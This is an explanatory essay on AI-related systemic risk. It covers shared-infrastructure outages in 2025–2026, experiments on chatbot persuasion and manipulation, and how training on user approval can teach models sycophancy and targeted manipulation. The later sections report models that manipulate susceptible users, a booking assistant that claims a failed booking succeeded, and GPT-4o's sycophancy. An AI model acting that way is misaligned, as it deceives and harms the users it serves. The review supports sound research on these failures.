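On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, disrupted services around the world for about 15 hours. Those affected included the payment app Venmo, the British bank Lloyds and the website of the UK tax authority, HMRC. According to Amazon, two copies of a program that maintained internet addresses got out of step and together deleted the address of a major database in Virginia, which many other AWS services needed. When the database came back after about three hours, the system that assigned servers to customers had so much work waiting that it failed too. This was a cascade inside Amazon and a common-cause failure for Venmo and Lloyds. The program was ordinary automation, and Amazon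 did not describe it as AI.

Two months later, on 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses and put out the traffic lights on many streets. Some of Waymo's driverless cars, which AI controls, stopped at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the blackout produced so many requests at once that staff fell behind.

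Human drivers met the same dark traffic lights, but each could decide without asking anyone. Waymo's cars shared one set of rules and one group of human helpers. Suppose such a group can answer 10 requests a minute, which is plenty on a normal day. If 60 requests a minute arrive for 10 minutes, 500 cars will be waiting at the end, and the last of them will wait another 50 minutes. Helpers who can handle scattered failures can therefore be overwhelmed by a failure that affects every car at once.

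The largest series of outages came in November 2026. The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, 'code orange' issued* reported seven between 12 and 17 November. Officials said they had no evidence that the outages were linked, but rumours and panic buying followed.

Microsoft's email service failed first, for nearly 24 hours. According to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026), three problems combined to cause the failure. A software change from July had left a hidden defect in the servers that direct traffic to Microsoft 365. About 15 hours before the outage, a routine change sent traffic from Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, through the same servers as email. Nearly 14% of the servers' capacity was also out of use for an unrelated reason.

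Problems that are harmless alone can cause failures when they combine. As a simplified example, suppose 100 servers each run at 80% of capacity. If 14 go out of service, the other 86 run at 93%. If traffic rises by 10% while all 100 are working, they run at 88%. If both happen at once, the load on the remaining 86 reaches 102% of capacity and they begin to fail, with each failure adding to the load on the rest.

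Microsoft's systems sent traffic from failed servers to healthy ones, as designed, which made the outage worse. International Business Times' *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage* reports that more than 80% of the servers stopped responding in less than two hours, and that barriers meant to contain such a failure did not work. Engineers then struggled to restart the servers because waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back. Nearly all of this resembles the failures Perrow described, including the safety mechanism that spread the fault.

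The outage disrupted essential services in Britain. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that some hospitals cancelled operations, some staff worked from paper records, and urgent cancer referrals were disrupted. Microsoft said the cause was "not related to cyber or AI", and El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that the company's later review also ruled out the use of AI tools. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported errors in the tools that connect their models to Microsoft 365, so an AI assistant that answered someone's email would have failed at the same time as the email.

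The next day, 13 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off anywhere in the country for more than four hours. The trouble began when a contractor, L3Harris, tried to install a router, a device that directs network traffic, in El Dorado, Arkansas. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, testified that the technician did not know about a fault in the main fibre-optic line. In Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), he says that the technician forced the change through and set off "a cascading event on a backup copper line". L3Harris instead stressed that two types of router were incompatible.

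On either account, the network filled with messages. Radar and communications became unreliable at times in 17 of 22 regional control centres, on the backup lines as well as the main ones (Los Angeles Times, *FAA leader faces Congress*, 2026). Bedford said he saw no evidence of any AI-related issue (Berger and Rose, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*, 2026). The FAA had recently begun to introduce an AI-enhanced tool called SMART, but its maker denied that it had played any part (Texas Public Radio, *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos*, 2026).

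The FAA case is also an example of people containing a cascade. The FAA stopped departures, which cut the load on a weakened system before it could fail completely. About 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that controllers and pilots brought them down safely with the radio and radar that still worked. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) cites Reuters figures of more than 1.5 million passengers affected and over 18,000 flights cancelled in three days.

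The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* reports that JPMorgan Chase blamed its 16 November banking outage on a software bug that affected its internal hardware. Nothing in the bank's explanation points to AI.

AI played an indirect part in the outage at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, on 17 November. AI had helped researchers discover two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. In October, US agencies told organisations to install fixes urgently, or to take vulnerable systems offline until they could. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, linked the outage to the fixes, because some systems did not come back up after staff installed them. The NSA said its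 critical missions continued.

A component that many organisations share can thus cause failures even if no attacker exploits it, because they all have to change it in the same few weeks. If AI finds flaws faster, they will have to make such changes more often and with less time to test them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that AI could cause more outages partly for this reason, according to Daily Sabah. But there is little evidence that this explains the November failures. The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* repeats a claim that attempts to fix flaws found by AI caused most of them, but the official explanations support this only for the NSA. Saman Zonouz, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, told the Anadolu Agency that the outages have more to do with adding new technology to ageing infrastructure than with AI.

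The November outages are therefore good evidence that societies already depend on shared systems with weak fallbacks, but not that AI makes failures more frequent. They still matter for AI because language models run in the same kinds of data centre, behind the same kinds of network, and companies increasingly connect these models to email and other everyday tools.

### When someone withdraws a model

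A company or government can withdraw a model while every server is still working. The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, is one example. A second data centre does not help, because it runs the same model. Organisations that have built their work around the model then have to move to another, which may behave differently on the cases they had tested. Advance notice would let them prepare, but there may be no time to give it if the model turns out to be dangerous.

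Italy's loss of ChatGPT in 2023 gives some idea of how quickly people can adapt. That March, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools to bypass the block also rose, so some programmers may have recovered by regaining access to ChatGPT.

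Those programmers relied on ChatGPT without depending on it, since they found another way to work within days. But ChatGPT was only four months old then, and they had learned their trade without it. A similar block might do more damage now, or in another ten years if new programmers have never worked without AI. A regulator would also find it harder to order one. If hospitals and benefit offices could not manage without a model, withdrawing it might hurt more people in the first week than leaving a serious fault in place, so officials would have a strong reason to wait.

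### AI also prevents failures

However, AI can also make essential services more reliable. In 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its weather model GraphCast had beaten the leading conventional system on about 90% of 1,380 measures of accuracy. An electricity company that knows sooner where a storm will hit can send repair crews ahead of it. AI can also detect the small changes in vibration or temperature that precede a breakdown. Even the NSA's outage was a side effect of closing security holes, which may be worth a short interruption.

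These benefits are real, but they mostly improve the average. Suppose a city of a million people has ten local power faults a year, and each cuts off 10,000 people for five hours, for a total of 500,000 person-hours without power a year. The electricity company then introduces AI that prevents half of these faults. But the AI has the same hidden flaw in every district, and once in 50 years on average, that flaw cuts off the whole city for ten hours.

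In a normal year, people now lose only 250,000 person-hours. They lose another 10 million in a citywide failure, which averages out to 200,000 a year over 50 years. The yearly average is therefore 450,000, so the AI has reduced the average loss by a tenth. But a year with a citywide failure is about 20 times worse than any year used to be. The company would probably not learn this from experience, because there is an 82% chance of no citywide failure in the first ten years.

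Whether the city is better off depends on whether harm grows in proportion to person-hours. Often it grows faster because people have no working alternative nearby, as with the pharmacies that shared one supplier, and because backup generators everywhere need fuel at the same time. The city can then be worse off even if the average improves. But if the same AI also gave early warning of the storms and overloads that cause citywide blackouts, it would improve both the average and the worst case.

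The outcome depends a lot on whether the company keeps its old methods. If engineers compare the AI's warnings with their own readings and can still run the grid without it, the AI mostly adds protection, and a shared flaw leads to some wasted inspections. If the company drops the old methods because the AI has done so well, it keeps most of the savings in ordinary years but loses the means to recover in the worst year.

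## What makes AI persuasive in conversation

An AI system can harm people by changing what they believe, even if it never breaks down. The change starts in a single conversation, which researchers have studied in controlled experiments with tens of thousands of paid participants. The participants talked to chatbots instructed to change their minds, mostly about politics. The main finding is that chatbots persuade by making many claims that seem relevant, and that people are bad at telling which ones are false.

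### How researchers measure persuasion

Suppose a woman reads a proposal to let police use live facial recognition in public places and rates her agreement at 40 out of 100. She then chats for ten minutes with a language model that researchers have told to argue for the proposal, and rates her agreement again. People in a control group also rate their agreement twice, but in between they have either no conversation or an unrelated one. If people who discussed the proposal with the model end at 52 on average and the control group ends at 43, the conversation had an effect of 9 percentage points.

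The control group is necessary because people may change their answers just from thinking about a topic for longer. Even with one, people who have just heard one side of an argument may guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly. The average effect also doesn't show how many people moved. An effect of 9 points could mean that everyone moved by 9 points, or that three people in ten moved by 30 and the rest didn't move.

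### Model size, personal data and training

The largest experiments of this kind appeared in *Science*. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. They collected 76,977 responses, which the paper first reported as the number of participants. A correction in February 2026 distinguished responses from participants, and fewer than 76,977 people took part.

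Conversation worked better than a written message. A 200-word message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by about 3 points more. However, *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which conversations and tailored messages did no better than a single basic argument. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that smaller studies disagree with theirs, but they had enough data to measure a 3-point difference reliably.

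Larger models were only a little more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing used for a model's initial training was associated with about 1.6 points more persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o that probably differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart, which is slightly more than Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a hundredfold increase in computing would add.

Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive in these experiments, though many people have worried that AI will use personal data to find each person's weak spot. The researchers gave some models a participant's first rating and the reasons behind it, and trained others on data that included age, gender and party. On average this added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. A chatbot without such data still responds to what the person has just said, so the experiments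 measure only what a profile adds to an ordinary conversation. In a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, messages written for a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones. Akbulut and colleagues, who cite that study, suggest that the results differ partly because researchers mean different things by personalisation.

Training a model specifically to persuade made more difference. Hackenburg and colleagues used over 56,000 conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For two freely available models, this added 2.3 points to the 7.3 they achieved without it. In an early version of the paper, the smaller of the two went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as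 persuasive as a much larger commercial model. A developer's safeguards on its best model therefore do little to stop someone who can train a small one. The same method added only 0.6 points to commercial models, perhaps because their draft replies were too alike for the choice to matter much.

### More claims and less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the instructions they gave the model. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.3 points. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points, the largest of any strategy they tried. Two techniques that political campaigners regard well did worse than the plain instruction. One was moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. The other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging.

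Strategies that led the models to make more claims were more persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims accurate. For the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate when it was instructed to focus on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Training with the reward model also made claims slightly less accurate.

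False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests that models which make many claims may run out of reliable facts and fall back on weaker material. If so, the false claims are a side effect of asking models for so many claims.

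A campaign that made its AI as persuasive as possible would also spread false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would shift people's views by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, would be false. The average condition produced 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were false.

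The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is not inevitable. When Hackenburg and colleagues held post-training constant, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. The models they tested date from May 2025 or earlier, and later ones may have more reliable facts to draw on.

### Persuading voters

People's opinions about a policy may be easier to change than their choice of candidate. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, with experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Participants talked for three to five rounds with a model that argued for one side.

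In the American experiment, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, models moved voters who favoured the other side about 10 points. Even the American effects are large compared with those of political advertising, which usually changes very few minds.

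The smaller American effect makes sense if chatbots persuade by giving information, because most Americans already knew a great deal about both candidates. David Rand, a senior author of this study and the one in *Science*, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that the models moved people by making many factual claims for their side. He adds that even accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* reports that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false statements than those arguing for left-wing ones. A campaign could therefore mislead voters more than its rival does without asking the model to lie.

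### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Political campaigns and fundraising drives already employ professional persuaders, so the effect of a chatbot depends partly on whether it persuades better than they do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in four experiments, in which human experts or AIs tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. Participants chatted by text and were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The first three experiments concerned ten British policy proposals, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AIs were leading models instructed to provide information.

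The human persuaders ranged from ordinary volunteers to world champion debaters. One group had come through a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 people. Another was a group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. These debaters chose the proposals themselves, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. The researchers also hired 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

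| Persuader | Effect compared with control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the persuasive effect of each volunteer, tournament winner and debater separately, and none exceeded the AI's. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

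In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and received about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. They were still 4.1 points behind the AI in the same experiment.

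The AI normally replied in under a second with 294 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's.

### Is the volume of information the cause?

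An AI at full speed made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a slowed version made about 12. The slowed version was 4.2 points less persuasive, or about 2.6 points per doubling of the number of claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling adds the same amount, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The first dozen claims would therefore add much more to the effect than the last dozen.

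People's ratings of their partners also fit this account. Slowing the AI lowered ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned by about 12 points each, but ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7. Once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a person or a machine made no clear difference.

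The experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of claims, because the researchers restricted speed and length together, and a shorter reply may explain each point less well. The platform also prevented the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while waiting for an answer. A campaign worker with prepared arguments might close some of the gap. All the persuaders were strangers, and a friend or family doctor might do better with far fewer facts.

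In the fourth experiment, participants talked with an AI or a canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for years. Compared with a control group, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

This shows that a chatbot can change what people do as well as what they say they think, at least when the stakes are small. It is weaker evidence that the volume of information is the cause. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, and earlier work by some of the same researchers found that conversations packed with information were less effective at prompting political action. People also rated the AI above the canvassers on everything the researchers asked about, including empathy, which may only mean that it left a good general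 impression.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study of 707 issues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, about a third of the effect on voters lasted more than a month. The longest follow-up is from September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A new offer to donate, made four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, showed no lasting effect from either the AI or the human persuaders.

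The remaining 1.9 points are small, so a single conversation has little lasting effect. But a difference that persists for ten months is some evidence that people weren't only telling researchers what they wanted to hear, since few would keep that up for so long. People talk to chatbots repeatedly, and nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations maintain the effect or add to it.

### What happens when a model tries to manipulate

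The experiments so far measured persuasion of every kind, but Akbulut and colleagues looked specifically for manipulation. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements.

About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one option. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal of promoting one option but was told not to deceive or invent facts, a condition the researchers call non-explicit steering. The rest talked to a model under explicit steering, which had the same kind of goal but was told to use manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, and casting doubt on what other people or the news say.

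The table shows how many people who started on the other side switched to the promoted option. The percentages come from the counts and odds ratios that Akbulut and colleagues report.

| Topic | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and investment, talking to the model changed many more minds than reading cards did. The conversations may have helped people understand the funds, so this difference alone does not show manipulation. On supplements, the model changed more minds than the cards only with explicit steering. The supplement cards may have been more persuasive because they took the form of reviews by other users. Participants also found the model less helpful and more repetitive on health, perhaps because its safety training made it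 stick closely to the information it had.

The model changed participants' behaviour less than their beliefs. After reading cards, 34% of participants agreed to sign a petition for the promoted side of the policy, compared with 39% under non-explicit steering and 40% under explicit steering. In the investment task, 52% of those who read cards staked part of a real bonus on their chosen funds, compared with 60% under non-explicit steering and 62% under explicit steering. The model had no clear effect on donations to a policy group or on willingness to pay for a trial of a supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were invented, but participants did not know that when they decided.

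Results also varied by country, and India often differed from Britain and the United States. Indian participants were less likely to strengthen a view they already held about a policy or supplement, but more likely to act on their choice. A developer that tests a model only on British and American users could therefore misjudge its effects elsewhere.

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to count manipulative cues, but only in the policy conversations. Cues appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, so the model used some even without instructions to do so. The higher rate under explicit steering made no clear difference to any of the policy outcomes.

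The results for individual cues were mixed. People changed their views less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned another group or cast doubt on other sources. These correlations are weak evidence that any cue makes the model more or less persuasive. Appeals to fear or guilt may put people off, or the model may use them more when someone is already resisting. None of the cues was clearly linked to what people did.

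One likely reason the extra cues made so little difference is that both versions of the model were already making a one-sided case in an engaging conversation, which may account for most of the persuasion. Manipulation can still help. On supplements, explicit steering persuaded 55% of people to switch, compared with 41% under non-explicit steering. The study shows that a developer cannot estimate a model's influence by counting its manipulative phrases, or judge its honesty by how much it persuades.

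### Can a flood of claims be manipulation?

A chatbot that offers 37 claims in 14 minutes seems to be giving people reasons, as rational persuasion requires. If the claims are true and fairly chosen, it would be odd to call the chatbot manipulative just because it knows a lot. But if the woman who was unsure about facial recognition needed two minutes to check each claim, checking them all would take her about an hour and a quarter, so in practice she has to take most of them on trust.

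Whether this bypasses her reasoning depends on why more claims persuade more. Each claim may give her a little more reason to agree, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to her. In either case she is still weighing reasons. But she may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the items. A persuader who relied on that would be exploiting a bias, which is a typical form of manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test the last one by adding irrelevant facts to a case and seeing whether it still becomes more persuasive.

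False claims strengthen the case for calling this persuasion manipulation. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people who heard a higher share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. Their reasoning may have been sound, but it started from false information. Argyle (2025) argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democratic persuasion works as it should only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A one-sided stream of claims that nobody has time to check does not meet that condition, even if most are true.

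Intent is little help in identifying manipulation here, because nobody has to plan the falsehoods. The reward model in the 2025 study scored replies only by how far they would change a person's mind, not by whether they were true. Klenk views manipulation as influence without regard for real reasons. On that view, a chatbot selected purely for its effect manipulates people even when most of what it tells them is accurate, while one that makes just as many claims but has to get them right does not.

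### Using the same method against false beliefs

AI's ability to supply facts quickly can also do good. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect showed no sign of fading after two months. A professional fact-checker who examined 128 of the model's claims rated nearly all true and none false.

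People who believe conspiracy theories have often been told they are wrong, but seldom by someone who knows the particular evidence they rely on and can answer it point by point. A friend would need days of reading to do this, and would probably lose patience before finishing. In this case, the volume of information an AI provides seems to help people reason, because it addresses the reasons they gave.

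A later test by Costello and colleagues, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), shows that the method does not inherently work better for true claims than for false ones. People discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o raised belief in the theory about as much as it lowered belief, and the ordinary version gave similar results. A further conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase in belief.

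Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Such a rule limits a chatbot more when it argues for something false, because fewer true facts support its case. The rule would do less to stop a chatbot from misleading people with selected true claims, and it works only if whoever runs the chatbot wants to apply it.

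## How training for approval can produce unintended manipulation

The chatbots in those experiments had instructions to persuade. A chatbot can also learn to manipulate people when nobody asks it to, because developers train it partly to give answers people approve of, and those answers are sometimes bad for them.

### How approval shapes a model

During post-training, a developer has the model write several answers to a prompt. People score the answers, or a reward model predicts the scores people would give. The developer then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats this process, called reinforcement learning, over many prompts.

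OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's scores combine several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The signal for whether users like an answer can come from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-up does not record why the user gave it. A man who asks whether he was right to shout at his brother may press the button because the advice was sound or because it took his side, and training reinforces the answer either way.

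*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why users' ratings can depart from their interests. People like to hear that they are right, and they usually rate an answer before they have seen its consequences. They also can't see everything the system did, so a user may thank a booking assistant for a ticket it never bought. Paid raters have similar weaknesses, but a model normally knows nothing about the rater who will score it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal much more about themselves in their messages, so a model trained on their ratings can learn tricks that work on particular kinds of users.

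### Why training can favour targeting

Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation. All users rate honest answers 0.6 on average. Susceptible users rate manipulative answers 0.9, and the rest rate them 0.2.

| What the model does | Score from susceptible users (2%) | Score from other users (98%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 |
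| Manipulates everyone | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.214 |
| Manipulates only susceptible users | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.606 |

Manipulating everyone scores badly, but manipulating only the susceptible users scores slightly better than honesty. A developer who tracked the average score would hardly notice the difference. If the scores are the share of answers that get a thumbs-up, the developer would need roughly 100,000 ratings of each version to detect it reliably, and even then it would look like a small improvement. Training can still favor this manipulation because it compares answers to the same prompt. When the prompt comes from a susceptible user, the manipulative answer scores 0.3 higher than the honest one.

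The model does have to recognise susceptible users fairly well. With these scores, manipulating someone raises the expected score only if the chance that they are susceptible is above 57%. Since just 2% of users are susceptible, a cue would have to be about 65 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance that high.

### Experiments with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether targeting emerges in practice. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds of training. As a therapist, it encouraged users to take drugs or commit violence if they said they wanted to. As a booking assistant, when its booking tool failed, it claimed the booking had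 gone through or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. The susceptible users' background descriptions hinted at gullibility or overdependence on the chatbot, a much stronger cue than most real conversations would offer. However, Williams and colleagues report that the result held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

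The experiments involved no real people, and nobody knows what share of real users would reward answers like these. Even a small share could be a lot of people. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from spring 2025, and 2% of that is 10 million.

A model that can't tell which users want flattery may learn to flatter everyone a little more. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a published set of simulated users for training empathetic chatbots. About a quarter of these users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied that share from 0% to 50%, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each mix, and tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault.

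Before this training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users raised that figure by 3 to 4 points, although repeated runs varied considerably. With no such users, it stayed at about 34%. Endorsement of at-fault posters rose almost as much when they asked the model to tell them if they were wrong (11 points on average) as when they made no request (13 points).

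The model could still tell who was at fault, but it had become readier to agree with everyone. It sided with blameless posters more often too, which was an improvement. When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model targeted particular users instead, as in the 2024 experiments. It endorsed validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other at-fault posters less often than before.

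The invented scores can explain the difference. Flattering everyone failed earlier because 98% of users strongly disliked it. Suppose instead that a quarter of users score flattery 0.9 and the rest find it only a bit dull. If the rest score it above 0.5, a model that cannot tell the two groups apart will average more than 0.6 by flattering everyone.

### Making people easier to satisfy

A system trained for approval can also score well by changing what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. If the developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may do better by soothing her worries about her health than by urging her to eat vegetables. Alice then eats badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have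 horrified her at the start.

In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob hates the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one +100. If leaving him alone earns 0, ten conspiracy theories earn

−100 + (9 × 100) = 800

so a system that maximises the total will convert him. Every score after the first is sincere, which is why better measurement of Bob's satisfaction would not solve the problem.

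Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would not fully solve the problem. If he had been a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system would try to keep him one. A therapy chatbot built this way might encourage a patient's unhealthy habits of thought because he approved of them when treatment began. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find that each either allows influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

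Forbidding all influence on preferences would also be a mistake. A good teacher changes what students enjoy, and most of them are later glad of it. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe welcome and unwelcome influence, so a developer has to make a moral judgement that cannot be derived from the scores.

For chatbots, this problem is still mostly theoretical. Training can teach a system to accept a bad score now for better ones later only if it counts rewards over a long period. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce much more harm than training over one or two steps. Better methods for long conversations could fix this instability.

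### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and realised by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

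OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A made-up example shows how changing the weights of different rewards can favor flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 for quality and 0.5 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 1. The honest answer wins by 0.90 to 0.76 if quality counts for 80% of the reward, but loses by 0.85 to 0.75 if quality counts for only half.

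OpenAI's checks before release failed for a similar reason. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process and trusted the users' reactions. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

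The episode is good evidence that ratings from real users can make a widely used model more sycophantic without anyone intending it. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish figures for how much each change contributed. The episode also doesn't show that the model had learned to identify susceptible users.

Training for approval is probably not the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of it in base models, which have not been through post-training, though a later check did not find it in OpenAI's base models. It also cites a comparison of 17 models in which post-training increased sycophancy, while larger size and training in reasoning helped models resist it.

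### What sycophancy does to users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum. Readers had judged all the posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models affirmed what the poster had done in 51% of cases. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so current ones may do better.

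Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a model that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose model took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had received sycophantic answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had not.

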